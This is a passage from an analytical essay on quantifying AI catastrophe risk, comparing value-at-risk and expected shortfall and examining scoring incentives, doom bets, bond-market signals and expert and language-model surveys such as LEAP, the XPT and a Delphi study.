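The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of a scoring function, and counting how often losses exceed the VaR also requires observed outcomes. The second premise is empirical. It holds completely for extinction and nearly so for a disaster that comes once in 200 years, but it fails for the accidents in A's and B's tables, which happen about once a century for one system and much more often across many systems.

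This shows only that the choice between VaR and ES has to rest on something else, such as what the number is for, and not that ES is the better measure. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing the disaster needs to know how large it would be, but the VaR at α = 0.99 is $10 billion in both tables.

Defenders of VaR have three replies.

**VaR needs fewer unverifiable inputs.** A and B cannot settle how bad the disaster would be, and their VaR does not require them to. This advantage comes from leaving out the quantity they disagree about, not from elicitability. Anyone who uses the VaR to set a budget will have to assume a size for the disaster anyway, perhaps without saying so. VaR also depends on one unverifiable input, the probability of the disaster, because it jumps to the disaster's full size once that probability passes 1%.

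The experts can instead report ES and show how it depends on the disputed figure. In their tables, ES at α = 0.99 is $5 billion plus half the cost of the disaster, so readers can put in their own cost and see the result. Sometimes there is a basis for estimating that cost. Carpenter and colleagues describe a US government programme that asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the insurers know which buildings they cover there. For AI, someone would first have to write similarly detailed scenarios.

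**VaR at a lower tail level can still be checked.** At α = 0.9, losses that vary continuously exceed the VaR about once in ten years, so a few decades of data would reveal a bad forecast. ES at the same level can't be checked this way, because it still averages in the disaster. It is $6 billion for expert A and $501 billion for expert B, and we can't tell which is right from years without a disaster. This limits the argument, because VaR keeps a real advantage for ordinary losses.

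But the check gives no information about the catastrophe. A and B have the same VaR at every level up to 0.995 and differ only above it, at losses that occur at most once in 200 years. Extrapolating from the levels that can be checked to the ones that matter requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts AI with asteroids, for which this extrapolation is reasonable. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can estimate how often large ones occur from the relation between an asteroid's energy and its frequency. Nobody has found a similar relation between small AI accidents and large ones.

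Even without past outcomes, a forecaster has an incentive to be honest if she expects that someone may one day score her forecast against the outcome. This reply is right that the first premise must include future outcomes as well as past ones.

The gain for VaR over ES is small, however, because the joint score gives a forecaster the same reason to report both numbers honestly, so reporting VaR alone only spares her one extra figure. Both incentives also depend on which forecasts are settled. If the organiser draws lots and settles one forecast in a hundred, every expected penalty shrinks to a hundredth of its size, but the honest report is still the best one because the lottery is independent of the outcome. After an AI catastrophe, the organiser, the forecaster or the money may be gone, so whether the score is settled depends on the event she is forecasting. Her honest report is then no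 longer certain to be her best one, whichever measure she reports.

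## Scores that are settled only after disaster, or only after survival

Whether anyone scores a forecast of catastrophe usually depends on what happens. People ask who foresaw a crisis only after it happens, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating the risk. A forecast of extinction can be scored only if people survive, so forecasters get the best score by reporting a probability of zero.

### Checking forecasts only after a disaster

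Lerch and colleagues use the term "forecaster's dilemma" for the incentive to exaggerate, and they demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome had its own average, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and varied around that average with variance 2/3. A perfect forecaster knew each average and reported it. An extremist also knew it but always added 2.5. A third forecaster always reported 0, the long-run average.

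| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always reports 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist beats the perfect forecaster on the largest outcomes because these usually combine a fairly high underlying average with a good deal of bad luck, which nobody can forecast. Among outcomes of 2, the underlying averages are about 0.67. The perfect forecaster is therefore about 1.33 too low, while the extremist, who reports about 3.17, is only 1.17 too high. When chance plays a small part, the perfect forecaster does better even on the extreme cases.

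Reporting whole distributions doesn't help by itself. Under the log score, where lower is better, the perfect forecaster beat the extremist over all cases (1.22 to 5.90) but lost on the largest 5% (2.30 to 1.88). Under proper tail-weighted scores, which also use the ordinary outcomes, the perfect forecaster came first again.

Lerch and colleagues' most striking case outside the simulation is the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Prosecutors put a group of scientists on trial for not warning the public, and in October 2012 a court sentenced six of them and a government official to six years in prison each for involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, by then reduced to two years. A seismologist who watched this would learn that giving a false alarm is much safer for them than failing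 to warn of a real earthquake.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes the same incentive for a doomsayer who predicts a financial crisis every year. Nobody remembers the prediction while the economy does well, but when a crisis comes, the doomsayer gets television interviews and sells books. Tichy's remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. About 10% of the years given a 10% chance of crisis, for example, should have had one. He illustrates the problem with a supermarket manager who looks only at items that sold no units on a given day. Every one of those items had a forecast above zero, so the manager concludes that the forecasts were too high. Someone who looks back over years without an AI catastrophe and concludes that everyone who gave it a positive probability was wrong makes the same mistake. But Tichy's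 remedy needs many forecasts with known outcomes in each group.

### The best report when scoring depends on the outcome

Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster has probability p, and she reports r. Someone will score her with probability a if the disaster comes and with probability b if it does not. Under the squared penalty she expects to pay

a × p × (1 − r)² + b × (1 − p) × r²

and this is smallest at

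r = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

That is her probability of disaster given that somebody will score her. It equals p only when a and b are equal.

| Chance of scoring after disaster (a) | Chance of scoring after no disaster (b) | Best report for someone who believes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% |

If the organiser knows a and b, and both are above zero, she can correct the distortion by scaling the penalties. For example, if only a quarter of the scores would survive a disaster, she can multiply the penalty after a disaster by four. For extinction, a is zero and no multiplier helps. The expected penalty is then (1 − p) × r², so anyone who is not certain of extinction does best by reporting zero.

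### What forecasters say about extinction questions

The forecasting site Metaculus has had a question of this kind, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, since 2017. By October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters had answered it, and the site showed a 1% probability. It resolves in January 2100.

One Metaculus user commented that the best strategy was to "assign the lowest possible probability", since a survivor would collect the points and nobody else would care, but called this a "pseudo humorous comment". In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a reader quoted the remark, thought that some forecasters took it seriously, and advised against deferring to the site on such questions. Another replied that the reward was worthless. He put the chance that Metaculus exists in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a given user is alive then at 1%, and the chance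 that such a user still cares about the points at 15%, for a combined chance of about one in 10,000. He argued that even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh that. He conceded that the incentive may matter for questions with shorter horizons, and he worried that discussing it openly could teach people to exploit it.

The reply seems right about 2100, but a reward too small to bias a forecaster is also too small to make her careful. The forecasts have not collapsed to zero. According to the same post, the Metaculus estimate of the probability that AI nearly wipes out humanity by 2100 rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023. We can't tell from these figures how much higher the estimates would have been under a neutral incentive.

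The Manifold prediction market *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* tries to get around the problem. If people are still here in 2100, a panel of experts will estimate how likely survival had been as of January 2024, and the market will pay according to that estimate. A trader who thinks the risk is high has a reason to bet that way, because the experts may agree that humanity was lucky to survive.

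The panel still meets only if humanity survives, so some of the bias remains. Take a trader who thinks the risk is either 1% or 60%, with equal chances, and who expects the panel to work out which. Her overall probability of extinction is 30.5%. Survival, however, would make the lower figure more likely, and the average verdict she should expect from a panel of survivors is only 18%. (Scoring forecasters against their peers, without waiting for 2100, is a separate approach.)

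### Experts A and B under the joint score

Experts A and B disagree about a disaster that would leave people alive to score their forecasts, so both kinds of selection can affect their scores. Both report a value-at-risk (VaR) of 10, in billions of dollars. A reports an expected shortfall (ES) of 55, and B reports 5,005. In a year when the loss is 10 or less, the logarithmic joint score is v/e + ln e − 1, where v is the reported VaR and e is the reported ES. For A that is 10/55 + ln 55 − 1, or about 3.19. A disaster adds the loss above 10, divided by 0.01 × e.

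| Case | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Year without a disaster | 3.19 | 7.52 |
| Disaster costing 100 | 167 | 9.3 |
| Disaster costing 10,000 | 18,167 | 207 |
| Expected score if A's table is right | 4.01 | 7.53 |
| Expected score if B's table is right | 94.0 | 8.52 |

Lower scores are better, and the expected scores rank the experts correctly whichever table is right. Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017) proved in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)* that this is essentially the only joint score for which the differences between forecasters' scores don't depend on the currency when, as here, the VaR and ES both lie on the loss side of zero.

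But no single year can show whether A or B is right. A scores better in a quiet year even if B's table is true, and B scores better in a disaster year even if A's table is true and the loss is only 100. An inquiry held after a disaster will therefore always favor the forecast that looks more cautious.

A decade is hardly more informative. Whichever expert is right, about 95% of decades pass without a disaster, and A then finishes some 43 points ahead. If one disaster does happen, B finishes ahead whichever expert is right, because B gains 157 points even from a disaster with a loss of 100, while A gains only 4.3 in each of the other nine years. So the ranking after ten years shows only whether there was a disaster. After 600 years it would be correct about 95% of the time if B is right and nearly always if A is right.

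Selecting which years to score also changes what the experts should report. If a commission will judge an expert only after a disaster with a loss of 100, the expert's best report is 100 for both VaR and ES, as if the disaster were certain. That report scores 4.6, better than either A or B. An expert who will be judged only on years with no loss should report a VaR of 0 and the smallest ES the rules allow, since the score keeps falling as the reported ES shrinks.

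### Paying the pessimist in advance

A payment made only if humanity survives can't reward a forecaster for a high estimate of extinction, because she never collects it if extinction happens. Some people have therefore made bets in which, as the economist Bryan Caplan puts it, "the optimist prepays the pessimist." The pessimist can spend the money right away, and if the world doesn't end, she pays back more than she received.

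Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announces a second bet, in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date.

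The break-even terms are simple if we ignore interest and default. Someone who puts the chance of doom at p, and receives 1 now, expects to repay R with probability 1 − p. She breaks even at

R = 1 / (1 − p)

Someone who receives money now and repays it only if there is no catastrophe breaks even by repaying 1/(1 − p) for each unit received, where p is their probability of catastrophe. At p = 10% that is 1.11. An optimist who puts the chance at 1% needs only 1.01 to break even, so any repayment between the two figures looks good to both sides. Someone who agrees to repay 2 appears to believe that the chance of catastrophe is at least 50%.

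The same device can turn the squared penalty into a score that nobody has to settle after a disaster. The forecaster who reports r pays (1 − r)² at the start and gets back 1 − 2r if humanity survives. (Above r = 0.5 the refund is negative and she owes more.) Her total loss is (1 − r)² if the disaster happens and (1 − r)² − (1 − 2r) = r² if it doesn't. These are the squared penalties, so her best report is again her true belief, provided she values a refund in ten or twenty years as much as money today.

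### Why the price is hard to read

Hardly anyone values a future refund at its full face value. If a forecaster values it at a fraction D of that amount and believes the probability of catastrophe is p, her best report is 1 − D(1 − p). With D = 0.8 and p = 0.5%, she reports about 20%. Impatience raises her report just as greater fear of extinction would.

Caplan made the equivalent point about his first bet. He saw it mainly as a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at 5.5% he could double his money in 13 years without betting against Yudkowsky. The table below gives the lowest probability of doom at which a pessimist would gain from each of two such bets, depending on the real rate at which she could borrow elsewhere. The second bet in the table is one of €10,000 that Colbourn made with Vasco Grilo in 2024, to be repaid double in January 2028.

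| Real borrowing rate | 2017 bet, doubling in 13 years | 2024 bet, doubling in 3.67 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | none needed | 29% |
| 15% | none needed | 16% |

Colbourn told readers that he could not get a bank loan because he lacked a stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10%. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. One commenter said that such a bet was really a four-year personal loan, and that Colbourn could have found better terms in that market.

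The risk of default also makes it harder to infer a probability of doom from the terms of a bet. If the probability of doom is p and the pessimist will repay with probability k when the world survives, the break-even repayment rises to 1/((1 − p)k) times the stake. A repayment of 1.39 times the stake is break-even both for a 10% chance of doom with an 80% chance of repayment and for a 28% chance of doom with certain repayment. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo calculated that he would come out ahead of a stock fund earning 5% a year if he received at least 60% of what Colbourn owed, and he went ahead because he trusted Colbourn to pay.

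Collateral would remove the risk that the pessimist doesn't repay, but if she has to lock up the repayment in cash, she has nothing extra to spend before the catastrophe she expects, which was the point of paying her first. A house would be better collateral because she can keep living in it, but Colbourn had heard from someone who consulted a lawyer that a contract securing the bet on his house would probably be unenforceable.

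Small stakes avoid most of these problems, but then the bet proves little about what the bettors believe, because a hundred dollars over 13 years is a cheap way to make a public statement. Yudkowsky wrote under Caplan's announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had noticed that Caplan kept winning his bets and wanted him to bet on the world's survival. Colbourn's main motive in 2024 was also to show that he was serious. The money went straight to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and he thought it would do more good there in 2024 than twice the sum would in 2028.

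Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. This argument has some force against someone who is 90% sure of extinction by 2030, but little at more moderate probabilities. A 10% chance of doom over 13 years is worth only about 0.8 percentage points a year on the interest rate, and few people would rearrange their lives for that. *You can't really bet on doom* adds that a pessimist can be right about the catastrophe and wrong about the date. If she bets on 2030 and the end comes in 2032, she has to repay before she dies. A reader of that essay pointed out that even someone who is 95% sure of the end should plan for the other 5%, the only case in which retirement savings matter.

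### Reading the same bet from interest rates

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. It doesn't differ much, which suggests government bonds as a larger source of data. The buyer of a 30-year bond also pays now and is repaid only if there is still someone to repay. Far more money is involved than in private bets, and the US government is less likely to default than an individual who expects catastrophe.

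Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, worked out what AI should do to real interest rates. In the simplest textbook model, the Ramsey rule,

real rate = ρ + g/σ

where g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future. An annual risk of extinction adds to ρ, because people save less for a future they may not see. Faster growth raises the rate too, because people who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and the 30% growth that some forecasters expect from advanced AI gives 31%. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly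 wrong.

Real interest rates are too blunt a measure of extinction risk at the probabilities that most forecasters give. The AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by 2100 is about 0.04% a year when spread evenly. That would raise the real rate by 0.04 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary market movements. Even a high rate would not show whether investors expected riches or extinction.

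Bond yields have not moved as the simple model suggests. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under a standard model, the fall implies that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extreme outcomes here include both extinction and an economy so rich that money stops mattering, since bonds are worthless in either.

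Andrews and Farboodi tested whether changing fears of extinction could fully explain their results. Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds worthless, so a higher chance of it should lower both prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change, significantly for maturities of nine years and more. Something besides fear of extinction must therefore have contributed, and they say they can't tell from their data what it was.

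Other results make the signal even harder to interpret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models whose weights anyone can download. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households whose share of the gains from AI depends on their wealth when the technology arrives. Their competition for wealth pushes one-year rates to between 10% and 16% without any fear of extinction. In a later model by Maresca, reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

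The size of the feared catastrophe can also change whether interest rates rise or fall. Extinction would make bonds worthless, so fear of it raises rates. A disaster that impoverished people but left governments paying their debts would make safe bonds more valuable, so fear of it lowers rates. If investors fear both, the two effects could cancel out.

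## How experts' estimates of AI tail severity are made

Bets and bond prices give no usable figure for an AI catastrophe, so most published estimates come from asking people. Whoever runs the survey chooses whom to ask, which sizes of loss to ask about and how respondents should write a small probability. Those choices largely determine whether anyone can calculate a value-at-risk (VaR) or expected shortfall (ES) from the answers.

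### The LEAP survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The respondents are computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and members of the general public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about AI disasters of two sizes.

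The smaller event was an AI-driven one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

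The larger one was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The overall figures in the last row come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

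| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. That disagreement is about severity, but each answer combines severity with the chance of any disaster.

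### From one probability to VaR and ES

Each answer gives the chance that the loss exceeds a single threshold. If we count losses in deaths and take the world population as 8 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe is 800 million.

Suppose a forecaster expects either no harm, an accident that kills 1,000 people (a 15% chance), or a catastrophe that kills 800 million (with probability p). The VaR at α = 0.99 jumps from 1,000 deaths to 800 million when p rises above 1%, which is the rapid-progress figure for 2030.

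| p | VaR at 0.99 | ES at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | 1,000 | 792 million |
| 1.00% | 1,000 | 800 million |
| 1.01% | 800 million | 800 million |

When p rises by 0.02 percentage points, the VaR becomes 800,000 times larger, while the ES rises by 1%. No forecaster can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that precisely. Many respondents probably answer exactly 1% because people like round numbers, so a regulator's policy based on this VaR would depend on how respondents round.

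The chance of catastrophe sets a floor on the ES. If that chance is at least 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes are all catastrophes, so the ES is at least 800 million deaths. If the chance is lower, the floor shrinks in proportion. The slow-progress figure of 0.08% gives a floor of 0.08 × 800 million = 64 million deaths, and the overall figure of 0.3% gives 240 million.

These floors assume that every catastrophe is as small as the definition allows and that nothing else in the tail does harm. If every catastrophe were extinction, the ES in the rapid case would be 8 billion, ten times the floor. LEAP's two thresholds are even further apart. Multiplying the experts' 62% by their one-in-four chance gives a probability of roughly 15% for the smaller event by 2031. The VaR in the slow case therefore lies between an event that kills 50 people (or does $100 billion of damage) and one that kills 800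 million.

The VaR can also jump when forecasters change their minds. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase moves the VaR at 0.99 from below 100,000 deaths to at least 100,000, and raises the lower bound on the ES from 30,000 to 100,000.

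A second, higher threshold narrows the range for ES considerably. XPT participants also forecast extinction, defined as a fall in population to below 5,000. Superforecasters' median estimates were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction from AI. If one person had given both estimates, extinction would make up 38% of the worst 1% of outcomes and other catastrophes the rest, so the lower bound on ES would rise from 800 million deaths to about 3.5 billion.

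In a comment on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, Vasco Grilo asked for more thresholds. He suspected that many forecasters who give a probability of "extinction" are picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of people, whereas reducing the population to 5,000 takes a loss of 99.99994%. This confusion changes an ES measured in deaths by at most 1%, but it matters a great deal to anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born.

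### Medians from different people

The calculation with the XPT figures has a flaw. The median answer to one question and the median answer to another may come from different people, and the pair may describe nobody's view. Suppose three experts give these probabilities for 2030:

| | More than 1 million deaths | More than 800 million deaths | ES at 0.99 is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert C | 20% | 0.01% | 9 million |
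| Expert D | 2% | 2% | 800 million |
| Expert E | 0.5% | 0.1% | 80 million |
| Median of each column of probabilities | 2% | 0.1% | 81 million |
| Average of the three distributions | 7.5% | 0.7% | 563 million |

None of the three experts believes the pair (2%, 0.1%). Someone who trusts them equally should average their distributions. This gives a floor about seven times higher than the one calculated from the medians, because the average reflects the full size of expert D's 2%. A median ignores how far out the extreme answers are. That protects a survey from a few careless respondents, but for a tail measure the extreme answers may be most of the information.

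The institute avoided this problem once, when it calculated how much of all catastrophic risk respondents attribute to AI. It worked out the ratio for each respondent and then took the median, which was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. The same could be done for ES if each respondent answered at several thresholds.

### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues came closer to eliciting a whole distribution in their survey of 272 experts. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

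| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

Saeri and colleagues report the average of the experts' distributions. This average is itself a proper distribution, so it avoids the problem with medians. Under business as usual, the experts on average assigned the catastrophic level a probability of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information.

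The VaR on such a scale is a category. At α = 0.99, that category is "catastrophic" for all 24 risks, even with precautions, because each has at least a 5% chance of reaching it. The VaR separates the risks only at much lower tail levels. At α = 0.8, for example, it is still "catastrophic" for dangerous capabilities and weapons but not for false information.

The ES depends almost entirely on the loss an analyst assigns to the top level. At α = 0.99, an analyst who assigns $100 billion gets an ES of $100 billion, and one who assigns $10 trillion gets $10 trillion. Even a good estimate of the average loss on that level would give too low an ES, because for dangerous capabilities the worst 1% of outcomes is only about the worst twentieth of the probability on the top level.

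The study's headline measure, mean severity on a scale from 1 to 5, does not replace expected shortfall (ES), because it gives the step from severe to catastrophic the same weight as the step from negligible to minor. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics between developers both average 3.49, although competitive dynamics have only a 16.6% chance of catastrophe.

The monetary scale also has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion falls into no level. The gap appeared when the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. Pilot testers had thought $10 billion was too low because some existing harms already exceed it each year.

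The Delphi panel's probabilities look high beside LEAP's. The panel gives more than 20% by 2030 to catastrophe from a single kind of risk, while LEAP's estimate is roughly 15% by 2031 for *any* AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Part of the difference comes from the definition, because the Delphi scale covers ten kinds of harm, including the loss of privacy and of democracy. An expert could assign probability to "catastrophic" while thinking of authoritarian rule with few deaths.

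The choice of people probably explains some of the rest. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form. Experts rated severity only in their own fields, where Saeri and colleagues acknowledge they may be especially worried. A similar concern applies to the XPT, where about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

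### Deaths and dollars

VaR and ES require every outcome to be on one scale, but most of these surveys measure severity in both deaths and money. The threshold for LEAP's smaller event is 50 deaths or $100 billion, which implies $2 billion per death. The Delphi study's catastrophic level begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The institute's newer project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death.

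Only the AIRO figure is meant as an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, and Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds for different harms may not match. But anyone who places the answers on a single loss scale has to pick a rate, and the highest implied rate is 20,000 times the lowest. An event that kills 10,000 people and destroys little property is a $1 billion loss at the Delphi study's rate and a $20 trillion loss at LEAP's.

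### Building the loss from parts

Another approach is to ask experts about the steps that lead to a loss and to calculate the total. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The general recipe is in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025):

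1. Choose a scenario, meaning a kind of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Estimate four quantities for a world without AI: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.
3. Estimate how each quantity changes if attackers have an AI model that reaches a certain score on hacking benchmarks.
4. Fit a curve to each estimate, draw random values from the curves many times, and combine them into a distribution of annual damage.

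For example, 50 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 1% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success, would do about $100 million of damage a year. The last step produces a whole distribution, so both VaR and ES can be calculated from it.

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than about probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Tail severity depends heavily on damage, so they disagreed most about one of the inputs that matter most to ES.

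The experts gave a central estimate and a range for each input, but a range gives little information about what lies beyond it. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a successful attack costs between $1 million and $100 million. A lognormal curve, a common choice for losses, matches this range, and so do two curves that follow the lognormal up to $100 million and a power law above that.

| Curve above $100 million | VaR at 0.99 | ES at 0.99 |
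|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $260 million | $472 million |
| Power law, tail index 0.67 | $292 million | $877 million |
| Power law, tail index 0.91 | $432 million | $4,751 million |

The expert's answer is the same in every row, but the VaR varies by a factor of less than two and the ES by a factor of ten. The analyst's choice of curve therefore affects the ES more than the expert's answer does. With a tail index of 1 or more, the ES would be infinite.

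Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They defend publishing the numbers because this shows experts where they disagree, and because a forecast that AI will multiply damage by ten can be checked against yearly losses, unlike a forecast of a "significant" rise. This is a good argument for ordinary years, but yearly losses will be little help in choosing between the three curves, which differ only above $100 million. Murray and colleagues also note that few harms so far can be traced to AI, and that for biological weapons the absence of recent attacks at least gives an upper limit.

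### AI models as experts

Few people know both AI and a field such as cybercrime well, so Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often more conservative, and their estimate of total risk was lower. Their estimates were also less uncertain, especially for more capable AI.

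That last difference matters for tail estimates because overconfidence lowers the ES sharply even when the central estimate is right. If a simulated expert in the example above gave the same middle value of $10 million but a range of $3.2 million to $32 million, the lognormal curve would have an ES of $66 million instead of $472 million.

Language models don't always give lower estimates than people. AIRO asks four leading AI models for forecasts and takes their median. In September 2026 the median was 0.47% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with 0.3% and 2% from LEAP's experts. For 2050 the individual models ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). All four forecasts are above 1%, so at α = 0.99 they imply the same ES floor of 800 million deaths, despite differing by up to a factor of five.

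Language models have the advantage that they can answer at dozens of severity thresholds without getting tired. Their answers could fill the gap LEAP leaves between 50 deaths and 800 million, but their accuracy is uncertain. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. Agreement between models and people is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models search the web before they answer, according to the institute's page for the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), and may have read the surveys.

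### Scenarios that nobody has written

All these methods start from a list of events. Carpenter and colleagues propose an ongoing process for adding to that list, which they call dark speculation. One team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats.

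In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) calls on the federal government to run an exercise for the most severe AI risks, modelled on the US terrorism exercise in which a caesium bomb explodes in Atlanta. Insurers in that exercise receive instructions specifying the street corner, the amount of caesium, the 100 pounds of TNT and the wind direction, and report their property, business-interruption and workers' compensation losses.

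One new scenario can change an ES greatly. Suppose a speculation team convinces expert A, from the opening example, that her table omits a disaster with a 0.1% chance and a cost of $1 trillion. Her VaR stays at $10 billion, but her ES rises from $55 billion to $154 billion.

The quoted instructions for the Atlanta scenario don't include a question about how likely the bomb is, and Carpenter and colleagues would add one. They argue that detailed stories restrain pessimism as well as complacency, because spelling out each causal step shows how much has to go wrong.

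Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports psychologists' finding that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overweight it once someone asks them to think about it. A vivid scenario also prompts people to think about the event. Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters stops the writers from defending their own scenarios, but the underwriters still have to read them, so they are still exposed to this effect. The cost estimates from such an exercise therefore deserve more trust than the probabilities.

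### The same question in a different format

Estimates of small probabilities can change greatly with the format of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey, run alongside the XPT, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the survey asked for odds ("1 in so many") than when it asked for a percentage. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out this result and suggested that a percentage scale draws people towards numbers between 1 and 99.

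An effect of that size would outweigh everything else in this kind of estimate. A 1% chance of catastrophe implies an ES of at least 800 million deaths. If the probability were a million times lower, the minimum would be 800 deaths.

It isn't clear how far this effect carries over to experts. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it had probably affected the tournament's participants less because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter answered that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be a thousandfold error. Nobody in the exchange could cite a test on experts. Another commenter doubted that the odds format was the cause and thought that showing a list of very rare events as examples would shift answers more.

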